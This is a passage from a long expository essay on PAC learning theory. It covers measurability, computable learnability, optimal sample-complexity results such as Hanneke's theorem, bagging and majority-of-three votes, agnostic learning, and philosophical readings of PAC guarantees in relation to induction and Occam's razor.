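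The failure probability is at most 2(1 − ε)^n for every target and every μ, so 36 examples are enough at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Pestov's general argument works the same way for any class with at most κ concepts, so the equivalence is in doubt only for larger classes.

### Conditions for a rigorous theorem

Blumer and colleagues call a class well-behaved if the events A and B of the ghost-sample proof are measurable for every Borel target, every measure, every n and every ε. They show that a class is well-behaved if it has a countable subclass such that every concept in the class is a pointwise limit of a sequence from the subclass. Rectangles satisfy this condition because every rectangle is a pointwise limit of rectangles with rational corners. The class of one-point sets is well-behaved but doesn't satisfy the condition, since a sequence of one-point sets converges to {x} only if its members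 eventually all equal {x}.

Krapp and Wirth extracted conditions for the agnostic version of the theorem in 2024 and revised their paper in 2025. They require three things of a class:

- For each concept, the set of correctly labelled examples is measurable.
- For all large enough n, the largest difference between a concept's error rates on two samples of size n is a measurable function of the two samples.
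- For the same n and every distribution, the largest difference between a concept's observed and true error is a measurable function of the sample.

They apply the theorem to classes defined by formulas in "o-minimal" structures on the real numbers, where every definable set of numbers is a finite union of points and intervals. These include the classes computed by neural networks with common activation functions.

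Gupta showed that a weaker condition is enough in the realizable setting, namely that the event B differs from a Borel set only by a subset of a set of probability 0. Gupta's example starts from a set A of real numbers that is not Borel but is the image of a Borel set under a measurable map. The class contains the empty set and {a} for every a in A. If the target is the empty set, and there is one example x and one ghost point x′, then B consists of the pairs (x, x′) with x′ in A and x ≠ x′. B is not Borel, but it has a probability under every μ.

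Some recent proofs avoid suprema over the whole class. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) uses a leave-one-out argument that requires only the learner's predictions and losses to be measurable. Even these can fail to be measurable when the class has finite VC dimension. Given one positive example x, the always-wrong rule predicts 1 at every point x′ up to and including x in the well-ordering, and the set of such pairs (x, x′) is not measurable.

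Set theory can affect learning even when every set has a probability. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, studied learners that see only positive examples and must return a member of C. They considered only measures concentrated on countably many points, under which every set of samples is measurable. They gave a class of VC dimension 2 for which the existence of a deterministic learner of this kind can be neither proved nor disproved in ZFC. If the learner also sees negative examples, every consistent proper rule learns every class of finite VC dimension under these measures, because the ghost-sample proof has no measurability problem.

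### Rules that a program can carry out

Pestov's rules rely on orderings that nobody can describe, which the usual definition of PAC learning allows. In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues introduced a stricter notion, computable PAC learning, which *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (2024) places between the usual definition and Valiant's efficient learning. The learning rule must be a program, and the hypothesis it outputs must also be a program, which decides whether a given instance is positive. There is no limit on running time. The usual version is agnostic, so the rule must halt on every labelled sample, even one that no concept in C fits.

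On the natural numbers every set is measurable, so the difficulties above disappear, but finite VC dimension does not guarantee that a computable proper rule can learn a class. Let each computer program i have its own two points, a_i and b_i. Let C contain {a_i} if program i runs forever, and {a_i, b_i} if it eventually halts. The VC dimension of C is 1. Suppose a computable proper rule learns C. If μ puts all its weight on a_i and the target contains a_i, then the hypothesis must also contain a_i once the sample is large enough, and only one concept in C does. Checking whether the hypothesis contains b_i would then show whether program i halts. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this for every i, so no computable proper rule learns C.

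An improper rule can learn this class, even in the agnostic setting. It searches a larger class, which contains both {a_i} and {a_i, b_i} for every i, and returns the set with the fewest mistakes on the sample, so it does not have to determine which programs halt. Only finitely many of these sets contain a sample point, and the others all make the same mistakes, so the search is finite. The larger class has VC dimension 1, so with enough examples the error is probably close to that of its best member, which is at least as good as the best concept in C. But improper rules do not solve the problem in general. As *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024) explains, proper and improper computable learning differ from each other and from ordinary learnability.

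In 2023, Delle Rose and colleagues showed that a class C has a computable rule, possibly improper, if and only if its effective VC dimension is finite. This dimension is the smallest k for which some program, given any k + 1 points, finds a subset of them that C does not pick out, and it is infinite if there is no such k. If C has VC dimension k, any k + 1 points have such a subset, but there may be no program that finds it.

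One direction follows from the coin-tossing argument. Suppose that a computable rule, given n examples, has error above 1/8 with probability less than 1/7 for every target in C. Given any 2n points, a program can run the rule on every possible sample from every labelling of those points. At least one labelling gives an average error of at least 1/4. That labelling cannot come from C, so the effective VC dimension is less than 2n.

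The one-inclusion graph algorithm works for the other direction, at least in the realizable setting. The learner lists the labellings of the sample and the test point that the program has not excluded, then makes a prediction with a finite calculation.

A class can have VC dimension at most 1 and infinite effective VC dimension. One such class C uses a separate block of m points for each program i and each size m. C contains the empty set and every subset that a program returns when run on one of its own blocks, provided the subset lies in that block. C shatters no two points, so its VC dimension is at most 1. But any program that tries to find missing subsets of m points fails on its own block of that size, because its answer there is in C. The effective VC dimension is therefore infinite, and no computable rule learns C in the agnostic setting.

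If the rule only has to halt on samples that some concept fits, it can learn this class by listing the concepts until it finds one that fits the sample. Sterkenburg (2022), in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, notes that a class of computable concepts need not have such a list. Agarwal and colleagues found that a class may not be computably learnable even when a program can decide which concept programs belong to it. Ackerman, Asilis and colleagues (2021), in *On computable learning of continuous features*, extended the definitions from discrete to continuous domains.

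In *Recursively Enumerably Representable Classes and Computable Versions of the Fundamental Theorem*, Kattermann and Krapp (2026) proved that every class whose members a program can list is computably learnable if the threshold may depend on the target. In the realizable setting, the learner can return the first concept on the list that fits the sample, as it did for the digit sets.

Kattermann and Krapp also showed that the effective VC dimension can take any value above the ordinary one. For example, if all blocks have the same fixed size m, the class still has VC dimension 1, but its effective dimension is m because no concept contains m + 1 points.

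The two dimensions are equal, however, if some computable rule always returns a concept in C with the fewest mistakes on the sample. Given d + 1 points, where d is the VC dimension, a program can run this rule on all 2^(d+1) labellings. The returned concept makes a mistake on at least one labelling, and no concept in C produces that labelling. Kattermann and Krapp conclude that the classical bounds on sample size hold for most classes that matter in practice.

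## 1989 to 2026: how large the sample must be

By the 1989 theorem, every consistent rule that returns members of C learns from a sample of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. No rule for a nontrivial class can learn from fewer than about ln(1/δ)/ε examples. These two bounds don't determine how the sample size needed by the best rule depends on d.

### A lower bound that grows with d

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (1989) that if C has VC dimension d ≥ 2, ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100, then every rule needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples.

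The proof adapts the coin-tossing argument for unlearnable classes. The opponent takes a shattered set of d points, puts probability 1 − 8ε on one of them, and divides the remaining 8ε equally among the other d − 1. Most examples are then repeats of the common point and give the learner no information about the rare ones.

1. A sample of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples contains, on average, (d − 1)/4 draws of rare points. With probability at least 0.079, it includes at most half of the rare points.
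2. If the opponent chooses the labels of the rare points by tossing coins, the rule is wrong on half of the unseen ones on average. These make up a quarter or more of all the rare points, so the average error is at least 2ε.
3. The error is never more than 8ε if the rule gets the common point right, as we may assume. An average of 2ε is then possible only if the error exceeds ε with probability greater than 1/7.
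4. The failure probability is therefore more than 0.079/7, or about 0.011, which is greater than δ.

For half-spaces with 1,000 attributes, d is 1,001. At ε = δ = 0.01, the new bound requires 3,125 examples, compared with 459 from the bound (1 − ε)^n. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) raised the coefficient from 1/32 to 1/12, which increases the 3,125 to about 8,300. The sample size in the 1989 theorem is about 8.3 million.

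Apart from constants, the upper and lower bounds differed only by the factor log(1/ε) that multiplies d in the upper bound. Some classes, such as conjunctions, were already known not to need this factor. There are 3^k conjunctions over k attributes, so counting gives an upper bound of order (k + log(1/δ))/ε. Conjunctions also shatter the k points that have exactly one attribute false, so d is at least k and the lower bound has the same order. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues asked whether some rule achieves order (d + log(1/δ))/ε for every class.

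### Why proper rules can fall short

A small class shows where the logarithm comes from. Let the domain have N + 1 points, let C consist of the one-point sets, and let ε be slightly less than 1/N. C has VC dimension 1. The opponent picks a target {x} at random and makes μ uniform on the other N points, so every label in the sample is 0.

A proper rule still has to return some one-point set {y}. Its error is 0 if y = x and 1/N otherwise, and an error of 1/N counts as a failure. Since x never appears in the sample, the rule can't distinguish it from the other points that the sample has missed. If the sample has missed k of the N points, the rule picks x with probability at most 1/(k + 1). For the rule to be reliable, the sample must contain almost all N points, which takes about N ln N draws.

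With a million points and δ = 0.05, every proper rule needs about 16 million examples. The improper rule that returns the empty set until the sample contains a positive example needs only about 3 million.

*Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet and colleagues, 2020) traces the general obstacle to the dual Helly number. This is the smallest k such that, whenever no concept fits a set of labelled examples, at most k of those examples are enough to rule out every concept. In the class above it is N + 1, because it takes all the points, labelled 0, to rule out every concept. Under general conditions on C, some proper rule has the best possible dependence on ε if and only if the dual Helly number is bounded. It is bounded for half-spaces, and the support vector machine, which picks the separating plane farthest from the examples, is an optimal proper rule for them.

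### Why voting helps

Suppose we run any consistent proper rule for the class of one-point sets on three separate blocks of m examples and take the majority vote of the three hypotheses. The vote contains a point only if at least two hypotheses do. If the three one-point sets are all different, the vote is the empty set, and its error is 0 because x has probability 0.

Each of the three hypotheses may be wrong, but the rule can return a wrong set {y} only if its block missed y, which has probability at most e^(−m/N). So two given blocks lead to the same wrong set with probability at most e^(−m/N), and some pair does so with probability at most 3e^(−m/N). This is at most δ when the whole sample has 3N ln(3/δ) examples. That size has no ln N factor, and for a million points and δ = 0.05 it is about 12.3 million.

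In 2015 Hans Simon turned this idea into a general argument. Suppose a hypothesis h has error e, and we draw m fresh examples that played no part in choosing it. About em of them fall in the error region of h. A second hypothesis g from C that is consistent with the fresh examples has therefore had em lessons inside that region. By the 1989 theorem, its error there is at most of order (d log(em/d) + log(1/δ))/(em). Multiplying by e gives the probability that h and g are both wrong at a random point, which is of order

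(d log(em/d) + log(1/δ))/m.

For a single consistent hypothesis, e may be as large as (d/m) log(m/d), in which case log(em/d) becomes log log(m/d). If e is of order d/m, log(em/d) is a constant and the extra factor disappears.

### Hanneke's theorem

Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, used this last case in an induction and settled the question. For every class with at least three concepts and finite VC dimension d (and the usual measurability), the sample complexity is of order

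(d + log(1/δ))/ε.

The rule divides the sample into quarters S₀, S₁, S₂ and S₃ and calls itself three times on S₀. Each call also receives two of the other three quarters, which it adds to every subsample it builds. The call that does not receive S₁ produces a vote that is independent of S₁, while every hypothesis from the other two calls is consistent with S₁. Simon's argument then applies, with the vote as h and any of those hypotheses as g. By the induction hypothesis, the vote's error already has the right order.

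If the final vote is wrong at a point, at least one of the three calls has a wrong majority there, and at least a quarter of the hypotheses from the other two calls are wrong there too. So if we pick a call at random, and then a random hypothesis from the other two, the call's majority and the hypothesis are both wrong with probability at least 1/12. The error of the final vote is therefore at most 12 times the average overlap.

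Hanneke's proof shows that (1800/ε)(d + ln(18/δ)) examples are enough. For rectangles at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 178,000 examples, while the 1989 formula gives 2,248. When d is large, Hanneke's formula gives the smaller number only for ε below about 10^(−66). The theorem establishes how the smallest sufficient sample size grows, but it doesn't help in choosing a sample size.

### Bagging

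The recursion also takes a lot of computation, because it produces about n^0.79 subsamples, or 59,049 for a sample of about a million. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, showed that bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, has the same guarantee up to a constant. Bagging makes many training sets by drawing examples from the sample at random with replacement, then takes a majority vote of the hypotheses learned from them.

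Larsen proved that 18 ln(2n/δ) training sets are enough, each with between 0.02n and n examples. For a million examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 316 training sets. The proof compares the vote with an imaginary one over all possible training sets. Wherever more than two thirds of the classifiers in the imaginary vote are correct, a random selection of a few hundred will probably have a correct majority.

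### Three hypotheses

Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, asked whether a majority vote of three classifiers is enough, when each comes from applying the same consistent rule to a separate third of the sample. They proved that the expected error is of the optimal order d/n, but their high-probability bound had an extra factor of order log log, which they conjectured was unnecessary.

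Simon had proposed a similar vote with nested blocks, so its three hypotheses learn from one third, two thirds and all of the sample. Aden-Ali and colleagues found classes and consistent rules for which this vote has error of order (d/n) log log(n/d) with probability at least 2/3. Nesting gives the hypotheses more data, but they share examples, so their mistakes overlap more.

In June 2026, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the conjecture. Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be the error regions of the three hypotheses. Where the vote is wrong, at least two of the three are wrong, so

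error of the vote ≤ μ(E₁ ∩ E₂) + μ(E₁ ∩ E₃) + μ(E₂ ∩ E₃).

We still have to bound the overlap between one pair of hypotheses. Let p(x) be the probability that the rule, trained on a random block of m = n/3 examples, is wrong at x. The blocks are independent, so both hypotheses are wrong at x with probability p(x)², and the expected overlap is the average of p(x)² under μ.

Points with a large p(x) must be rare. Let G be the set of points with p(x) > a, and let β be its measure. On average the hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction a of G. But a block contains about βm points of G, and the hypothesis fits all of them, so the 1989 theorem limits how much of G it can get wrong. Comparing the two gives

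β ≤ (160/(am)) (d ln(e/a) + 1), where e is now the base of natural logarithms.

The average of p(x)² is the integral of 2aβ as a runs from 0 to 1. The factor a cancels the 1/a in the bound, and the integral of ln(e/a) is 2, so the expected overlap is at most 320(2d + 1)/m. For a single hypothesis, the expected error is the integral of β alone, so the 1/a remains and the bound keeps a logarithmic factor.

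This controls only the expected error, and applying Markov's inequality to it would cost a factor of 1/δ. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy therefore bound the average of the q-th power of the overlap, which is the probability that q fresh points all land in it. They show that it is at most (62,400(d + q)/m)^q. Applying Markov's inequality to the q-th power of the error, with q equal to ln(1/δ) rounded up, turns the factor into an added term. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the vote is at most

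10^7 (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

Rawal first found a longer proof, and they then used GPT-5.5 Pro to search for a shorter one.

The constant 10^7 makes the bound far too large for practical use. For rectangles at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is 700 million examples. The vote over one-inclusion graph hypotheses described earlier has a bound of the same order with much smaller constants, about 740 examples here. The constant 10^7 comes from the successive estimates in the proof, and nobody has shown that three voters need that many examples.

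*The optimal information complexity of VC learning* (October 2026) reaches the optimal order by another method, a randomized vote of five. It shows that, whatever the sample size, the learner's mistakes on a collection of points give at most order d information about which of those points were in the training sample.

### Reading the formula

If we ignore constants, the sample size (d + log(1/δ))/ε is proportional to 1/ε. With natural logarithms, d = 10 and δ = 0.05 give about 13/ε, which is 130 examples at ε = 0.1 and 1,300 at ε = 0.01. The 1989 formula for consistent rules grows by a factor of about 15 over the same range when d is large, because it also includes the factor log₂(13/ε), which rises from 7.0 to 10.3.

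Increasing confidence takes fewer extra examples than increasing accuracy. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0025 raises the 130 to 160. The relative increase shrinks as d grows, and with d = 1,000 the same change adds only 0.3 per cent. A learner with enough examples to be accurate on a complicated class therefore needs relatively few more to have high confidence.

### When no concept is right

Agnostic learning drops the assumption, made so far, that some concept in C fits the labels perfectly. The examples are now pairs (x, y) drawn independently from any distribution on X × {0, 1}, so the same point can occur with different labels. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it predicts the wrong label for a fresh pair. Let L* be the infimum of the errors of the concepts in C. The class is agnostically learnable if some rule and threshold guarantee that, for every distribution, the error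 exceeds L* + ε with probability at most δ. So ε now bounds the excess error over L*, which may itself be large.

We saw earlier that uniform convergence makes the same classes learnable in both settings. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, prove this directly, by turning any rule for the realizable setting into an agnostic one:

1. Draw a sample and ignore its labels.
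2. Run the realizable rule on every labelling of this sample that some concept in C produces, and keep all the resulting hypotheses.
3. Return the one with the fewest mistakes on a fresh labelled sample.

One of the labellings in step 2 comes from the best concept in C. On that labelling, the realizable rule probably returns a hypothesis close to that concept. Because the list of hypotheses is finite, a fresh sample is enough to find one nearly as good as the best concept. The proof doesn't use uniform convergence, so it also works when the learner knows that μ belongs to some family.

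For rectangles at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the four-strip bound gives 407 unlabelled examples for the first step. Rectangles pick out at most about 1.1 billion subsets of these, so Hoeffding's inequality gives about 20,200 labelled examples for the last step, compared with 176 for the realizable problem. The method is also slow because it runs the rule once for each labelling. Some slowness is unavoidable. For half-spaces, finding a nearly best concept is NP-hard in the agnostic setting.

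### From 1/ε to 1/ε²

The sample size increases because choosing between concepts can mean deciding which way a coin is biased. If the class is {{a}, {a, b}} and every example is b, with label 1 in either 55 or 45 per cent of cases, the wrong concept has an excess error of 0.1. With n tosses, the observed frequency typically differs from the true one by about 1/(2√n), so detecting an excess error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. For δ = 0.05, it takes about 270 examples to detect an excess of 0.1 and about 27,000 to detect an excess of 0.01. In the realizable case, the corresponding numbers are 29 and 299.

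In general, the agnostic sample complexity is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², so making ε ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many examples. Ben-David and colleagues note in their survey of earlier results that returning a concept with the fewest mistakes on the sample achieves the optimal order, so there is no extra logarithmic factor for voting to remove.

The 1/ε² rate describes the worst case over all values of L*. Devroye and Lugosi showed in 1995 that, for a fixed L* up to 1/4, the failure probability can fall no faster than exponentially in nε²/L*, which leaves room for faster learning when L* is small. In August 2026, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, found a rule that is optimal at every L*. If D stands for d + log(1/δ), its excess error is at most a constant times

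√(L*D/n) + D/n,

and a lower bound of the same form holds for every rule. Solving for n gives a sample size of order D(L*/ε² + 1/ε). The table shows the factor that multiplies D, ignoring constants.

| L* | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1,100 |
| 0.25 | 35 | 2,600 |

The 1/ε term dominates when L* is smaller than ε, and the 1/ε² term dominates when L* is larger. The rule does not require L* or δ as input. It extends the one-inclusion graph from the labellings that concepts in C produce to all possible labellings, then combines predictions from successively longer parts of the sample. The proved constant is 7 × 10^8 for δ up to 1/2.

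In November 2026, Ben-David and colleagues studied learning with an imperfect class but no label noise, where a fixed function determines every label but need not belong to C. The required sample size depends on the diameter K, the largest number of points on which two concepts in C disagree. If K is infinite, the learner still needs a sample of order at least log(1/δ)/ε². If K is finite, the rate is 1/ε, and for fixed d and δ the sample size is of order K^(1/3)/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. The previous upper bound was of order K/ε.

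Their rule finds a concept with the fewest mistakes, then changes that concept's prediction at each sampled point to match the observed label. Memorising these labels is safe because each point always has the same label.

The exponent 1/3 comes from a balance between two ways of learning. Suppose C has two concepts, which label K points all 0 or all 1. The opponent gives these points total probability q, and fixes each label by one toss of a coin with a small bias γ. Choosing the wrong concept costs about qγ, so the opponent sets qγ to about ε. The sample contains about nq of these points, and the learner can succeed in either of two ways:

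- It can detect the bias, which takes about 1/γ² of the points, so n must be about 1/(εγ).
- It can memorise enough labels to make up for choosing the wrong concept, which takes about γK of the points, so n must be about Kγ²/ε.

The learner will use whichever method needs fewer examples, so the opponent does best by making the two numbers equal. This happens at γ = K^(−1/3), where both are K^(1/3)/ε. With K = 1,000, the bias γ is 0.1 and the learner needs about 10/ε examples.

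## What a PAC guarantee justifies believing

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that we have no non-circular reason to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. A PAC guarantee looks like an answer to this problem of induction, since it is a proven statement about the step from observed to unobserved cases.

In *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"* (2009), a summary of their 2007 book, Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni begin with the usual contrast between deduction and induction, that a valid deduction never leads from truths to a falsehood but an induction can. They think this contrast is misleading. In a review also titled *Reliable Reasoning* (2008), Kelly and Mayo-Wilson describe the book's problem as finding the sense, if any, in which inductive inference is reliable. The PAC definition gives one such sense, but it is easy to misread.

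### What delta describes

Suppose a rule meets the definition at ε = δ = 0.05, and a learner applies it to a large enough sample. The learner chooses δ before seeing any data, and δ bounds the probability of drawing a sample for which the rule's hypothesis has error above ε. After the draw, the hypothesis, the target and μ are all fixed, so the error either exceeds ε or it does not. The guarantee therefore does not imply that the resulting hypothesis has a 95 per cent chance of being approximately correct.

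In the two-point class {{a}, {a, b}} with μ(b) = 0.1, the failure probability with 29 examples is at most 0.047. If the learner draws a every time and returns {a}, the error is 0 or 0.1, depending on the target. If the sample contains b, the error is 0. The figure 0.047 is an average over all samples and doesn't describe any particular one.

Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, makes the same point about such guarantees in general. They describe what to expect before sampling, and afterwards the learner knows only that a reliable method selected the hypothesis. In a 2025 sequel, Sterkenburg describes two ways to apply the guarantee to a particular outcome, neither of which makes δ the probability that the selected hypothesis is bad. Following Ronald Fisher, the learner can reason that either the hypothesis is good or something exceptional has happened, and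 then dismiss the exceptional case. Following Jerzy Neyman, the learner can adopt a policy of acting on whatever the rule returns, which will go wrong at most a fraction δ of the time in the long run.

### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them in light of evidence. They object that a learner who has seen the sample needs the probability that this hypothesis is bad given this sample, and that δ is not that probability.

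To calculate the probability that its answer is wrong given the sample, the learner needs a prior probability for each target. Suppose the learner knows that μ(b) = 0.1 and has drawn a 29 times. If the two targets were equally likely beforehand, the probability that {a} is wrong is about 0.045, close to the 0.047 probability that 29 draws all miss b. If {a, b} had a prior probability of 0.99, the probability that {a} is wrong is about 0.82, even though the rule, the sample and the guarantee are the same.

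The guarantee still holds in the second case. A sample containing only a has a probability of about 0.057, and the rule fails on about 82 per cent of such samples, so these failures have a probability of about 0.047. Over many problems of this kind, the rule fails less than 5 per cent of the time. A learner who follows Neyman's policy and ignores the higher failure rate on all-a samples discards information.

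The guarantee holds for every prior over the targets in C and the measures on X. Under any such prior, the overall probability of failure is an average of failure probabilities that are all at most δ, so it is at most δ too. It is also the average, over samples, of the probability of failure given the sample. By Markov's inequality, for any t > 0, the learner therefore has probability at most δ/t of drawing a sample given which the probability of failure exceeds t.

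If δ = 0.0025, a Bayesian who accepts the theory's assumptions is at least 95 per cent sure, before seeing the examples, of ending up at least 95 per cent sure that the hypothesis has error at most ε. For the two-point class at ε = 0.05, this takes 117 examples, compared with 59 at δ = 0.05. The learner doesn't have to state a prior, which helps when nobody knows what the prior should be.

*Reliable Reasoning* does not argue for this approach over the Bayesian one, an omission Kelly and Mayo-Wilson criticize. *Statistical Learning Theory as a Framework for the Philosophy of Induction* presents them as two paradigms, with the Bayesian one starting from a known subjective distribution and the other assuming an unknown objective one.

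Strevens (2009), in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, asks what learning theorists could tell a traveller about to board an aircraft. They cannot call the theory of aerodynamics well supported, because in their view only methods are justified, not the beliefs they produce. They can say only that the theory came from a method that will eventually lead to the truth.

This criticism is fair when applied to guarantees about the long run, but Strevens also applies it to statistical learning theory, where it is too strong. A PAC theorist can say how often the method goes wrong with the amount of data the engineers had. If a method of designing aircraft fails at most once in a million uses, a traveller who knows nothing else about this aircraft has a good reason to board it. The all-a sample shows why it matters that the traveller knows nothing else.

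### Exact success, eventually

Strevens's complaint fits an older theory of learning better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* traces this non-statistical tradition to Hilary Putnam in 1963 and E. Mark Gold in 1967. Gold studied how a learner could work out a language's grammar. In one version, the learner receives an endless sequence that eventually includes every instance with its label, and updates its hypothesis after each one. The learner identifies the target in the limit if, from some point on, its hypothesis is always exactly the target.

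This standard involves no probability measure, so it doesn't require independent draws, and it allows no error. But it gives no sample size, and in general the learner cannot determine whether it has already changed its hypothesis for the last time.

Neither PAC learnability nor identification in the limit implies the other. The class of all finite sets of natural numbers is not PAC learnable, because its VC dimension is infinite. But the memorising rule identifies each of these sets in the limit, since it is exactly right once all the members have appeared.

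A class can also be PAC learnable but not identifiable in the limit. Suppose the domain is the rational numbers and each concept contains all the rationals up to some real number. The rule that returns all the rationals up to the largest positive example needs only 29 examples at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, by the strip argument for rectangles with one strip instead of four. But no rule identifies all these concepts in the limit, because there are uncountably many of them and a rule can return only countably many hypotheses, since there are only countably many finite labelled samples of rational numbers.

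Valiant thought the inductive inference research that followed Gold came closest in rigour to his 1984 paper. In his view, the older approach differs because it infers a general rule from too little information to deduce the rule reliably. An arbitrary set of polynomially many positive examples is not enough to reliably determine even a single conjunction. A conjunction becomes learnable when the examples are random and the learner only has to do well on examples from the same source.

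A guarantee about the limit also does not constrain what a rule does in the meantime. A rule could return the empty set for the first million examples, then start returning sensible hypotheses, and still identify the same targets. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson credit this objection to Wesley Salmon. A rule with the same delay could still be PAC, but its threshold would have to be at least a million, which would reveal the delay. Identification in the limit suits an inquirer who wants the exact truth and can wait indefinitely, while PAC learning suits someone who has to act on a limited sample and can accept a small error.

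### What the guarantee takes for granted

The PAC guarantee assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging μ and that the target lies in C. The theory does not justify either assumption.

Sterkenburg describes the assumption about μ as a kind of "uniformity of nature" assumption, which is what Hume asked us to justify. The assumption can fail because of the learner's own actions. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson give the example of a rule that predicts lung cancer from nicotine-stained clothes. The rule may be accurate in the population that supplied the data, but it would not predict the effect of a government laundry policy, because the policy would change the distribution.

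The assumption that the target is in C (realizability) is less of a problem. Even without it, the counting argument for a finite C bounds the probability that some concept in C with large error fits the whole sample. The learner needs realizability only to guarantee that some concept in C fits, and it can tell from the sample if none does.

With a small class, a perfect fit is good evidence, but there may be no concept that fits. If C contains every subset of X, some concept always fits, but on a large domain the fit is no evidence about the unseen points, because a concept with the opposite labels on all of them fits equally well. The "no free lunch" theorems generalise this. In one version, which goes back to David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer in the early 1990s, all learning rules do equally well on unseen points when averaged over all possible targets, so none beats random guessing.

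In a reply developed with Peter Grünwald, Sterkenburg argues that learning methods can have a theoretical justification, though some authors have concluded that none is possible for any learning rule. The reply distinguishes a rule with its class built in from a method that takes the class as an input. The theorems show that every rule with a fixed class fails for some targets. But the guarantee applies to the general method of returning the best-fitting concept in whatever class the learner supplies. If that class has finite VC dimension, the method will probably come close to the best concept in it. Sterkenburg calls this justification "model-relative".

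A PAC guarantee does not answer Hume, who would ask why we should trust the hypothesis class. Sterkenburg accepts this and draws on Charles Sanders Peirce and Isaac Levi, who held that inquiry starts from beliefs we do not actually doubt and that the useful question is how to improve them. I think this is the right way to read the theorem, though it sets the sceptic's question aside.

### Occam's razor

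A learner that has to choose the class might choose a simple one because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses. Blumer and colleagues argued for this principle in their 1987 paper "Occam's Razor", measuring the complexity of a hypothesis by the length of its description in bits.

Fewer than 2^(k+1) hypotheses have descriptions of at most k binary digits. By the counting bound, if one of them fits ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, it is probably approximately correct. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires 107 examples for k = 10 and 731 for k = 100. An Occam algorithm returns a consistent hypothesis with a description of at most ℓ^c m^α digits, where ℓ is the length of the target's description, m is the sample size, c is at least 1 and α is less than 1. The permitted length grows more slowly than the sample, so a large enough sample gives a guarantee.

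The argument depends only on how many short descriptions there are, not on their being short. Judea Pearl noticed this in 1978, in an earlier argument of the same type. The notebook entry *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* gives a case in which we number all computer programs and, with n examples, consider only those whose numbers are primes up to n. For n = 100 there are 25 such programs, and the probability that any with error above 0.1 fits every example is below 0.001. For large n, most of the programs are very long, but the bound works just as well.

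Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) proved a parallel theorem for an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which chooses from an equally large set of the most complex hypotheses and needs the same number of examples. If the original theorem justified preferring simple hypotheses, this one would justify preferring complex ones. Herrmann also objected that the length of a description depends on the language used.

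Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that there may be no "most complex" hypotheses, because a hypothesis can have infinitely many descriptions. More importantly, they point out that the set an Occam algorithm searches always contains the target, since ℓ^c m^α is never smaller than ℓ. An arbitrary set of the same size may not contain any hypothesis that fits the sample. Herrmann's algorithm therefore needs the further assumption that some hypothesis in its set is similar enough to the target to do so.

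But Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that the theorem does not make simple hypotheses more credible. Description length is a convenient way to order hypotheses, and a learner using another order would also reach the target eventually. With the digit sets described earlier, if the thousandth digit came first in the learner's list, the learner would need no examples to find it, but it would then need more examples to find other digits.

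Herrmann also complained that the implication runs only from Occam algorithms to learnability. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt had proved a partial converse in 1990, for classes in which we can add a finite list of exceptions to any hypothesis. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023) strengthened it by making the hypothesis's length independent of δ. These results show that if such a class is learnable, it has an Occam algorithm, but not that this algorithm is better than other learning algorithms.

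Sterkenburg's own defence of the razor applies to classes of hypotheses instead of individual ones, and measures simplicity by VC dimension. Unlike description length, the VC dimension doesn't depend on the language used to describe the hypotheses. It can disagree with other ideas of simplicity. For example, the class of sine curves has only one parameter, the frequency, but its VC dimension is infinite. Because of such cases, Harman and Kulkarni prefer to call the VC dimension an alternative to simplicity, but Sterkenburg thinks that a class flexible enough to fit any data is complex in a perfectly good sense.

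A learner who wants a guarantee needs a class of finite VC dimension, and a smaller dimension gives a stronger guarantee. The learner should therefore express prior knowledge in as simple a class as that knowledge allows. The class should not be simpler than that, because a class with only one concept has VC dimension 0 and needs no examples, but its concept may be badly wrong.

Sterkenburg's sequel extends the argument to learners who cannot justify a small class. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's method of structural risk minimisation divides a large class into a sequence of smaller ones, and picks the hypothesis with the lowest sum of observed error and a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of its class. For example, suppose there are 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, and δ = 0.05. If the best concept is in the 25th class, the bound on the excess error is about 44 per cent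 lower than for an unpenalised search of the largest class. If the best concept is only in the last class, the bound is about 2 per cent higher. So the method can be a good choice even for a learner with no opinion about whether the target is simple.

Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022), in *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, compared the two methods on one simple and one complex class. The penalty gave the better bound when the data came from the simple class and the worse one when they came from the complex class. This is compatible with Sterkenburg's argument that a large gain in one case comes with a small loss in the other, but it counts against the stronger claim that simplicity is a sign of truth.

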